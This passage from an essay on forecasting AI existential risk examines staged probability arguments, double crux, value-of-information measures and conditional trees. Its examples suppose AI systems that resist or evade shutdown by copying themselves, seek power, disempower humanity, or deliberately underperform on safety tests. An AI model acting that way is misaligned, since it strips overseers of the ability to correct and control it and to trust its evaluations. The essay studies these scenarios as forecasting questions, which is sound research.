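Wallace and the engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for very different reasons. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The engineer expects them to be feasible and hard to align, but thinks warning shots and corrections will prevent damaging failures. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible, the product of Wallace's numbers would rise tenfold to 17%, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

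Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would rise about 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. Most reviewers gave the incentives premise a probability between 50% and 90%, so it explains little of the disagreement. Their comments often mentioned warning shots. Kokotajlo, for example, thought there were many ways the world might not get a suitable one. A promising crux therefore seems to be whether small failures will come first and whether people will respond to them.

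In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but far lower on costly failure (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). They put the overall probability at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would build APS systems and find them hard to align, but their overall estimate was lower because they thought those systems much less likely to do irreversible harm.

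Carlsmith said that their written arguments had not moved him much. In this case the map located the disagreement without narrowing it.

Putting a number on each premise also makes it harder to combine several people's answers. The median of the twelve reviewers' totals is a little under 3%, but multiplying their median answers for each premise gives about 9%. For the superforecasters, multiplying the medians gives a lower figure, 0.2%, than the reported total of 1%. Combining totals seems better because it keeps each person's premises together, while multiplying the medians can produce a set of beliefs that nobody on the panel holds.

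### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that long chains of premises mislead people, an error he named the "multiple-stage fallacy." His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

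Yudkowsky argues that people go wrong in three ways. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A milder statement of the idea, *Multiple stage fallacy*, grants that Silver may have been right to think Trump's nomination unlikely in advance. His more probable mistake was to assume that after winning four stages, Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

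Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so they will end up near 1.6% with six premises and near 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. But he admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that the format made no difference.

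Soares gave probabilities for both versions of the argument. His answers to the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers to the six premises multiply to 69%. The longer chain did produce a lower number, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, so that gap must come mostly from their views about AI.

The format may matter more for people with middling probabilities. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Adding ten percentage points to each of his six answers gives 1.8%, so a modest understatement at every step could explain the difference. The same change multiplies his total by 4.5 and Kokotajlo's by only 1.7.

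Soares suggests also writing a chain of conditions for survival. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The probabilities are again middling, but in this chain they make catastrophe look likely.

Carlsmith answers this point well in his replies, which are printed alongside Soares's comments. People could survive without all three conditions, for instance if a mediocre research culture solved an easy problem, so the 22.5% is right only if each condition is necessary. He adds that some outcomes do require many things to go a certain way, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. An argument should therefore be split into as many premises as it has separate uncertainties, and he thought three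 was close to the minimum for this one. He doubted that routes outside his premises accounted for more than half of the risk. But he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in a complete loss of control than he had assumed.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman made a staged estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and had looked for other routes to success. He accepts that it is hard to think as if you had seen the earlier stages succeed. But he notes that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who pass each step, with decent results, and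 that two alleged failures don't show that the method usually fails.

People still disagree about how much careful conditioning helps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, and said that each was conditional on the others. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that intending to condition on earlier stages doesn't mean you have done so. He also listed routes that the stages left out, including people gradually losing influence to AI systems.

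Pessimists can make the same mistake. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers can't get them all right the first time. If developers have a 95% chance of handling each change, and the changes are independent, their chance of handling all 24 is 29%. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need 99.6% on each. But the changes may have a common solution. Someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no image generator would learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing colours at once.

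Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes a related model in which catastrophe happens only if every layer of protection fails. If there are four independent layers and each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%. Grossi argues that even someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should estimate a higher risk than such a calculation gives, because the layers depend on each other.

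One remedy for missing routes is to add them to the formula. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), doom requires transformative AI (p₁) and an AI takeover (p₂), followed by either of two failures (p₃ and p₄), one of alignment and one of corrigibility, meaning openness to correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If the last two failures each have a 30% chance, the risk after a takeover is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%. A chain with only one of them would give 30%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses a sum instead of a single product. It adds the probability of existential outcomes that come through a civilization-scale catastrophe to the probability of those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power.

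The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences between staged estimates, but not to abandon the stages. An organizer can ask each expert for a direct estimate first, then for a probability for each premise, and then for an explanation of any gap between the two results. A gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, but it gives the expert a reason to recheck both. Good Judgment's survey asked superforecasters whether the product of their staged estimates differed from the overall estimate they would have given directly.

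### Larger maps

When people work through a chain of premises, they have to remember for themselves how one belief affects the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is, alignment research and governments each independently have an 80% chance of failing. If progress is slow, each has a 20% chance. Overall, each has a 50% chance of failing, and a person who multiplies these gets a 25% chance that both fail. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 34%, because fast progress makes both failures more likely.

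A map can include such shared causes. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and how they relate, building on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node in such a diagram is an uncertain question, and an arrow means that the answer to one question affects another. The project drew on published work and conversations with experts, and its software can take probability estimates.

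A later MTAIR model, described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023), turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program with about 150 elements. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises, use any reviewer's, or weight the reviewers differently. They can also give weight to "outside view" arguments that don't depend on the six steps, such as a comparison with the fate of other species once humans became more capable than they were.

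Participants in a workshop on the model found faults in its premises that adjusting the probabilities could not fix. They thought it odd to require a stage with a trillion dollars of damage, because an AI system could take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure. They also noted that some developers might succeed at alignment even if it is hard, and that their systems could help defend against the others. Someone estimating the chance of a costly failure therefore has to average over worlds with and without such defenders. Several participants wanted to split alignment difficulty into two premises, one about whether people will build misaligned systems and one about how hard it is to build aligned ones.

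The modellers hope that working on a shared model will reduce polarization. They cite a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan after analysts introduced a model. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the organizations were choosing among practical options rather than trying to agree on the probability of something unprecedented.

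Users can also enter a range of values for each premise, but the result then depends on whether they report the median or the mean. Suppose Ana can't decide whether to give each of two premises a probability of 10% or 90%, and thinks both values equally likely. The product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if she had given each premise 50%. Bates relies on this difference in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calls means misleading when uncertainty is this wide, gives a best estimate of 1.6%, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the mean is the relevant figure if Ana has to decide whether to pay for protection, because 25% is her probability that both premises are true.

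### Safety cases

AI developers and regulators have begun to use argument maps for a narrower purpose, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test results. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't give criminals useful help with cyberattacks. The supporting claims might be that the model failed a set of hacking tests, that the tests covered the skills that matter, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the case a "defeater". One defeater in this example is that the model may have performed badly on purpose.

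Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a method called Assurance 2.0 to try to assign a level of confidence to this type of argument. They found it hard to express confidence as a number, though trying to could improve the case. Part of the difficulty is that claims can depend on each other. Suppose a case needs ten small claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, confidence in the main claim can be only 60%. If they are either all true or all false together, it can be 95%. In the worst case, the ten 5% doubts add up and confidence is 50%.

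Barrett and colleagues propose using a Delphi panel made entirely of language models to estimate confidence in the smallest claims. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. The panel would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it would have the same weaknesses as the simulated cybersecurity experts.

A safety case is easier to check than Carlsmith's argument because it concerns a system that already exists, so investigators who doubt a claim can run another test. They can't do this for the claim that a future AI would permanently disempower humanity.

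### Whether mapping and explaining improve judgment

The best evidence for argument mapping comes from teaching. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped the arguments in philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, they improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. Markers who didn't know which group had written each essay also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. These are large effects for a course. But the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the seminar students received individual feedback every week, which may have helped as much as the maps did.

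*Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) reports that students taught with mapping software gained more than three times as much as students taught by other methods. The maps also revealed that students often treated a premise that helps another premise as a separate reason, the error that would have changed Ana's 58% to 12%.

Trials of a tool called BARD come closer to expert elicitation. Its users build a diagram of causes and probabilities, much like MTAIR's, and exchange their work through a Delphi process. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. The BARD teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher on three reasoning problems. This comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of teamwork, but an earlier experiment with people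 working alone found an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The problems had correct answers that followed from the information supplied, so BARD helps people reason correctly from given probabilities, but on AI risk the probabilities themselves are in dispute.

Explaining how something works may also make people less sure that they understand it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain step by step how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would work. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who only listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

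Crawford and Ruscio (2021) reproduced only half of this result in three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. If the same is true of AI risk, asking experts to describe how an AI would seize power, or how people would stop it, may make them less confident in the story without changing their estimates.

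Giving reasons can even make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' rankings. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. The students who wrote down reasons had probably focused on features that were easy to put into words. Experts on AI risk could likewise give too much weight to a premise because they have a ready argument for it.

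The danger is probably smaller for AI risk, because nobody has had the kind of feedback on it that makes intuitions about food worth protecting. But the experiment is another reason to record a direct estimate before asking for premises and reasons, since the original judgment may not be recoverable afterwards.

No published trial seems to have tested mapping, BARD or step-by-step explanation on estimates of AI risk. The reviews of Carlsmith's report had no comparison group, and the published summaries give only one set of numbers for each reviewer, so they can't show whether working through the premises changed anyone's mind. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of experts to estimate the risk directly and the other half to estimate the premises. If the second group's overall estimates were much lower, that would be experimental support for the multiple-stage objection on the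 subject where people most often raise it, although it wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

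## Finding cruxes and measuring how much they matter

Carlsmith's reviewers could compare their numbers premise by premise, but two people can disagree about a premise even when neither would change their conclusion if they turned out to be wrong about it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux for finding the disagreements that would change people's conclusions.

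Suppose two people disagree about a claim, A. CFAR defines a double crux as a second claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The person who believes A would give it up if they learned that B was false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if they learned that B was true. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check. Finding B counts as success even if nobody yet knows whether it is true, because the two people now agree on what evidence would settle their disagreement.

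### Double crux on an AI question

Suppose Ana says that AI is dangerous and Ben says the danger is hype. They first restate their disagreement as a specific claim, so that they are arguing about the same thing. They choose the claim that the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%, which Ana accepts and Ben rejects.

Ana and Ben then each list their reasons alone, so that neither anchors on the other's. Ana writes that companies are racing and that nobody could shut down a capable system that resisted. Ben writes that people have controlled dangerous technologies before and that engineers can always switch a computer off. For each reason, they ask whether they would change sides if it were wrong. Ana realizes she would still be above 5% if the companies stopped racing, so the race isn't a crux for her. But she would drop below 5% if she were sure that people could always shut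 a system down, and Ben would go above 5% if he were sure that they couldn't.

Before accepting this as their double crux, they imagine it settled each way and check whether either of them hesitates to change their mind. Ben pictures an AI system that survives a weekend by copying itself to a forgotten server, and notices that he isn't worried. He would worry if skilled engineers had been trying to stop it for months, so he and his partner rewrite the claim to include that condition. They still can't check the claim today, so they look for another crux that will be settled sooner. They might ask whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to turn it off.

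The most common mistake is to argue about a supporting point. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien attributes this partly to wanting to win, since someone who wants to win may bury the real crux in a list of eleven other points. Ben may be right that companies aren't racing, but if that isn't a crux for Ana, spending an hour proving it won't change her estimate. She can save him the time by telling him at the start that it isn't a crux for her.

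A crux can also be too vague to test. If Ana and Ben had stopped at "AI will become uncontrollable", they could watch the same incident in 2029 and both feel vindicated. Sabien describes a group of CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

Some beliefs have no single crux. A person might have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, and CFAR advises saying so and carrying on. The search for a crux can also end at a disagreement about what counts as evidence. If Ana trusts theoretical arguments and Ben trusts only demonstrations, they have learned something about each other but have no experiment to run next.

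No controlled trial of double crux seems to exist. Sabien reports some preliminary success but acknowledges that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". A reader commenting on *Double crux a strategy for resolving disagreement*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suspected that finding the crux might contribute little, and that people argue better because they have a goal other than winning. A trial could test this by comparing pairs who use double crux with pairs given a different cooperative task, such as summarizing each other's position.

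### Value of information

Double crux is easiest to apply when a belief would flip completely. But probabilities usually move by degrees, and the events that would move them may be unlikely. Value of information (VOI) accounts for both the size and the likelihood of these changes by measuring how much a person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer to another question.

The calculation needs four numbers: the person's current probability of catastrophe (p), the probability that the crux event happens (q), and the probabilities they would give to catastrophe if it happens (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀). It also needs a measure of uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use entropy, which is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%:

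H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

VOI is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty the person expects to have after learning the answer:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

The largest possible VOI is H(p), because learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all uncertainty about it. Dividing VOI by H(p) therefore gives the question's value as a fraction of that maximum. The table works through two examples from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' account of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration.

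| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two, weighted by likelihood | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.769 | 0.073 |
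| VOI | 0.042 | 0.0075 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The concerned person's crux is a reassuring event and the sceptic's is an alarming one. Each is about as informative as the best question that the median member of that person's group had in the collaboration. (The institute's published VOI figures are on a base-10 scale, which makes them smaller by a constant factor but doesn't affect the shares.)

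Which crux is better depends on the measure. The concerned person expects to move by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the sceptic by less than 1. The concerned person's crux has more than five times the VOI, but the sceptic's has a larger share of the maximum. The institute chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. That seems right for sceptics, whose cruxes would otherwise all look worthless, but a government that counts expected deaths might prefer percentage points.

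VOI can also show that an apparent crux is only a supporting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a participant with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her probability of an AI catastrophe was 3% whether or not this happened, so the question had a VOI of zero for her.

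### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

In both columns of the table, the two possible future beliefs average out to the present one. This must be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If Ana's probability is 25% but she expects next year's evidence to lower it to 20% on average, she already has a reason to lower it to 20% now.

She may still know whether her estimate will probably rise or fall, because only the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, has to equal her current one. The concerned person in the table has an 80% chance of becoming slightly more worried, balanced by a 20% chance of becoming much less worried. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities, come close to this ideal. Dai and colleagues compared prices before and after 2,088 smaller questions were settled. The average price afterwards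 was within one percentage point of the starting price, whether the starting price was high or low.

Two people can expect to agree more in future, because each can expect the other's view to shift towards their own.

### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people. To measure the gap, the institute asks what each person would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. It counts the gain in logarithmic score, a relative of the Brier score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. For two people with probabilities a and b, the two gains add up to

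D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

VOD is the gap now minus the expected gap after the answer is known:

VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here w is the probability of the crux event. The two people may also disagree about w, so the institute combines their estimates using the geometric mean of odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues discuss two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. The crux is whether testers will find by 2030 that AI has the abilities Ana and Ben ended up asking about.

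| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | D (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |
| Probability that they do | 15% | 31.5% | | |

The combined probability of the event is 22.17%, so the expected gap afterwards is 0.2217 × 1.603 + 0.7783 × 0.923, or about 1.074. Learning the answer should therefore remove roughly 5.3% of the disagreement. With the same weights, the expected gap in percentage points falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculated the 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the original 22.7 points.

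If the testers find nothing, Blake and Yael both become less worried, and the gap between them shrinks because Yael's estimate has much further to fall. Blake expects this more than Yael does. He thinks the testers will probably find nothing, so he expects her estimate to fall to about 21.1% on average. Yael expects her own estimate to stay at 22.9% on average and Blake's to barely move. The predicted convergence comes almost entirely from Blake expecting Yael to be reassured.

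If Blake and Yael had given the event the same probability, neither could have expected the gap between their forecasts to shrink. Each would expect both forecasts to stay the same on average, and the average gap between two forecasts can't be smaller than the gap between their averages. So CFAR has a good reason to require that people disagree about the crux itself.

### Why strong shared cruxes are rare

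Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example of an almost perfect double crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused an enormous acceleration in economic growth by 2030, and both would lower them to below 1% if it didn't. Learning whether this happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

But for these numbers to be consistent, Alice must give the acceleration a 1% chance and Bob a 44% chance, so nearly all of their disagreement about the end of the century becomes a disagreement about the next few years. When two people's forecasts are further apart, they must disagree about the event to an extreme degree. A sceptic at 0.1% who would go to 90% after some event can't give that event more than a 0.11% chance, since the risk from scenarios where it happens can't exceed the total risk. Someone at 25%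 with the same crux would give it about a 28% chance, so the two would have to differ by a factor of 250 on the probability of something that could happen by 2030.

People who disagree about 2100 rarely disagree as much about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament often made similar short-term forecasts. A pair may therefore search well and argue in good faith but still not find a strong double crux, because their disagreement may be about what happens after 2030.

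### Divergent cruxes and red flags

The institute calls a question with a positive VOD, like Blake and Yael's, a convergent crux. A divergent crux has a negative VOD, so the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

One divergent crux in the collaboration was whether several well-known AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030. Riley, at 30%, thought this 20% likely, and would go to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, at 0.0000001%, thought it 1% likely and would not move either way. With the institute's combined weights, the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33. Riley alone would expect no change. The gap grows because Claire doubts that the researchers will halve their estimates, and so expects Riley to end up more worried. Divergent cruxes don't help people reach agreement, but they show whose judgment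 each side trusts.

A red flag is an event that would make someone much more worried if it happened, however unlikely they think it is. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%, if AI systems caused two mass-casualty disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. But the median sceptic gives such disasters only a 0.25% chance, so for someone with exactly these numbers the value of information (VOI) is about 0.7% of the maximum.

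VOI depends more on how much of a person's total risk comes from scenarios where the event happens than on how rare the event is. For this sceptic, those scenarios contribute 0.25% × 1.3%, or about 3% of the total. VOI is the better guide to which questions to study now, while a list of red flags is more useful for deciding in advance what should trigger an emergency response.

### Conditional Trees

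All these measures depend on someone thinking of a good question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's attempt to find such questions systematically. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and each path ends in a probability for the main question. Here the main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

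Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for the person's probability of extinction, then for events that would change it. The events had to be at least 10% likely and usually formed a path of growing danger through 2030, 2050 and 2070. People whose questions proved to be among the most valuable would earn $1,000. The experts were not a representative group. The institute found them through its funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

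Most of the suggestions were too vague to forecast. One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over some important part of their lives. A team of question writers turned this into a list of measurable events, such as AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year. The team wrote 75 questions from 24 interviews this way.

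To rank the questions, eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The experts had too little time, so five colleagues who knew them well guessed their views. The institute kept 11 of its own questions, most of which had scored highly, and added two from forecasting websites. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, while 11 concerned experts each answered three or six. The institute later gave the superforecasters two more of its own questions.

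The stand-ins for the experts did badly. Their rankings of the questions about 2030 ran opposite to the real experts' rankings. The experts gave second place to a question that the institute had picked at random from the low-scoring ones. That stage probably eliminated many questions that the experts would have valued.

The table shows the average share of the maximum VOI for five of the highest-scoring questions.

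| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
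| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, there is no AI system that is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions about visible harm were the most informative for the superforecasters, and questions about alignment were the most informative for the experts. This pattern is only suggestive because there were so few participants. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions.

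A single participant could also decide the ranking. Among the 2030 questions, the one about people losing access to banking and voting ranked first for superforecasters because of one participant, for whom it scored 25% of the maximum. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their total risk came from cases where it did. The other seven thought the event much more likely and, on average, would barely have changed their estimates.

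McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. For 2030, their questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the same superforecasters had already helped filter the institute's questions for VOI, while the website questions were chosen for their popularity. Still, it is good evidence that these superforecasters would learn little about extinction from the answers to the most popular AI questions.

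### Joining the questions

Shares of the maximum VOI can't be added up across questions because the answers overlap. For example, an AI system that seeks power might also be the one that kills a million people. To combine questions in one tree, the institute listed all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to the superforecasters' four best questions. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%, and participants could see the overall risk their answers implied.

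That implied risk averaged 0.94%. It rose more than tenfold if all four events happened and fell to about 0.3 times its starting value if none did. It rose to 6.2% if AI systems killed a million people without an effective response and experts also agreed that small groups would be able to make an extinction-level pathogen.

The same superforecasters had averaged only about 0.25% in the main survey, about seven months earlier. Two of them had since roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either events in the meantime or thinking through 16 futures might explain the increases, but there was no comparison group to test these explanations.

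A finished tree can be useful even to people who disagree with its probabilities. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown of a problem with your own probabilities to see what result they give. The public can do something similar with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on a forecasting website that pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators.

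Interviews and question writing are expensive, but language models might do some of the work. Dai and colleagues gave eight models recent news about 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for a crux that would be settled within a 30-day window. They scored each crux by how much the market's price moved around the time it was settled. Three of the strongest models of early 2026 did better than picking a moment at random. The best averaged 0.016 on the entropy scale, compared with 0.007 for random moments. The other five models did not clearly beat the random baseline.

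Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the main question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 when they did. Another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the news, so that question scored 0.002. This scoring method is hard to extend to extinction, because no one could collect on a winning bet, but the choice of threshold matters for any crux.

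### A conditional forecast is not a causal claim

VOI shows which events would be good signals, but not which would make the world safer. Suppose Ben would halve his risk estimate if five leading safety researchers halved theirs. Paying the researchers to announce lower estimates wouldn't reduce the risk itself.

Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have answered as Ana did about the AI treaty, taking into account everything an event would tell them about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore decline to say whether participants thought the events themselves would be good or bad.

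Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If they are asked to suppose that an AI system has resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture it fighting off a government, while a sceptic may picture a glitch that barely meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts then differ partly for this reason, and the crux needs to be defined more precisely, as Ben did with his.

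Forecasts can get closer to cause and effect by holding other conditions fixed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes asking for a forecast under every combination of the relevant variables, then comparing combinations that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but feasible for an AI forecaster. Nobody has yet shown that this works. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

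### Incoherent answers

Conditional forecasts are hard for people too. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give answers that were logically possible. The survey checked each set of answers against a simple rule, where U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event:

P(U) > P(U | C) × P(C)

Suppose Ben puts the risk at 1%, gives the crux event a 30% chance and says the risk would be 5% if it happened. The cases where the event happens then contribute 0.30 × 5%, or 1.5%, which is more than his total. For his total to be the weighted average of the risks with and without the event, the risk without it would have to be −0.7%, which is impossible. The survey prompted people with inconsistent answers like these to revise them, and the researchers followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent.

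The rule catches only impossible answers. If Ben changes his 5% to 3%, he passes, but he has now implied that the risk would drop to 0.14% if the event didn't happen. He may not believe that. In the adversarial collaboration, the institute didn't ask participants for this last number. It calculated the number from the others:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / (1 − P(C))

Numbers calculated like this always average back to the starting belief, so the averages in the tables above only check the arithmetic and can't show whether the person was consistent. Any carelessness in the other three answers also affects VOI and VOD. It would be safer to ask for both conditional probabilities, show people the overall risk those probabilities imply, and let them decide which of their numbers to change.

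## Setting up an adversarial collaboration, and how such projects have gone in science

In an adversarial collaboration, two people who have found a crux agree on how to test it and what each will conclude from the possible results. They do this before seeing any data, and they commit to publishing together whatever the outcome.

The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez ran an adversarial collaboration in the 1980s. Latham had evidence that letting people help set a goal makes little difference to their commitment or performance. Erez had evidence that people do better when they have discussed the goal and accepted it. According to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a society of organizational psychologists, each systematically reviewed the other's studies. They then designed new experiments with a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator. In their 1988 paper,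 they traced much of the conflict to the instructions. Erez's experimenters had only told people their goals, while Latham's had also explained the reasons for them.

Thirteen years later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. Locke told them it wasn't, and they apologized in an *Erratum* (2001). But they also wrote down a protocol, and their own dispute illustrates why one is useful.

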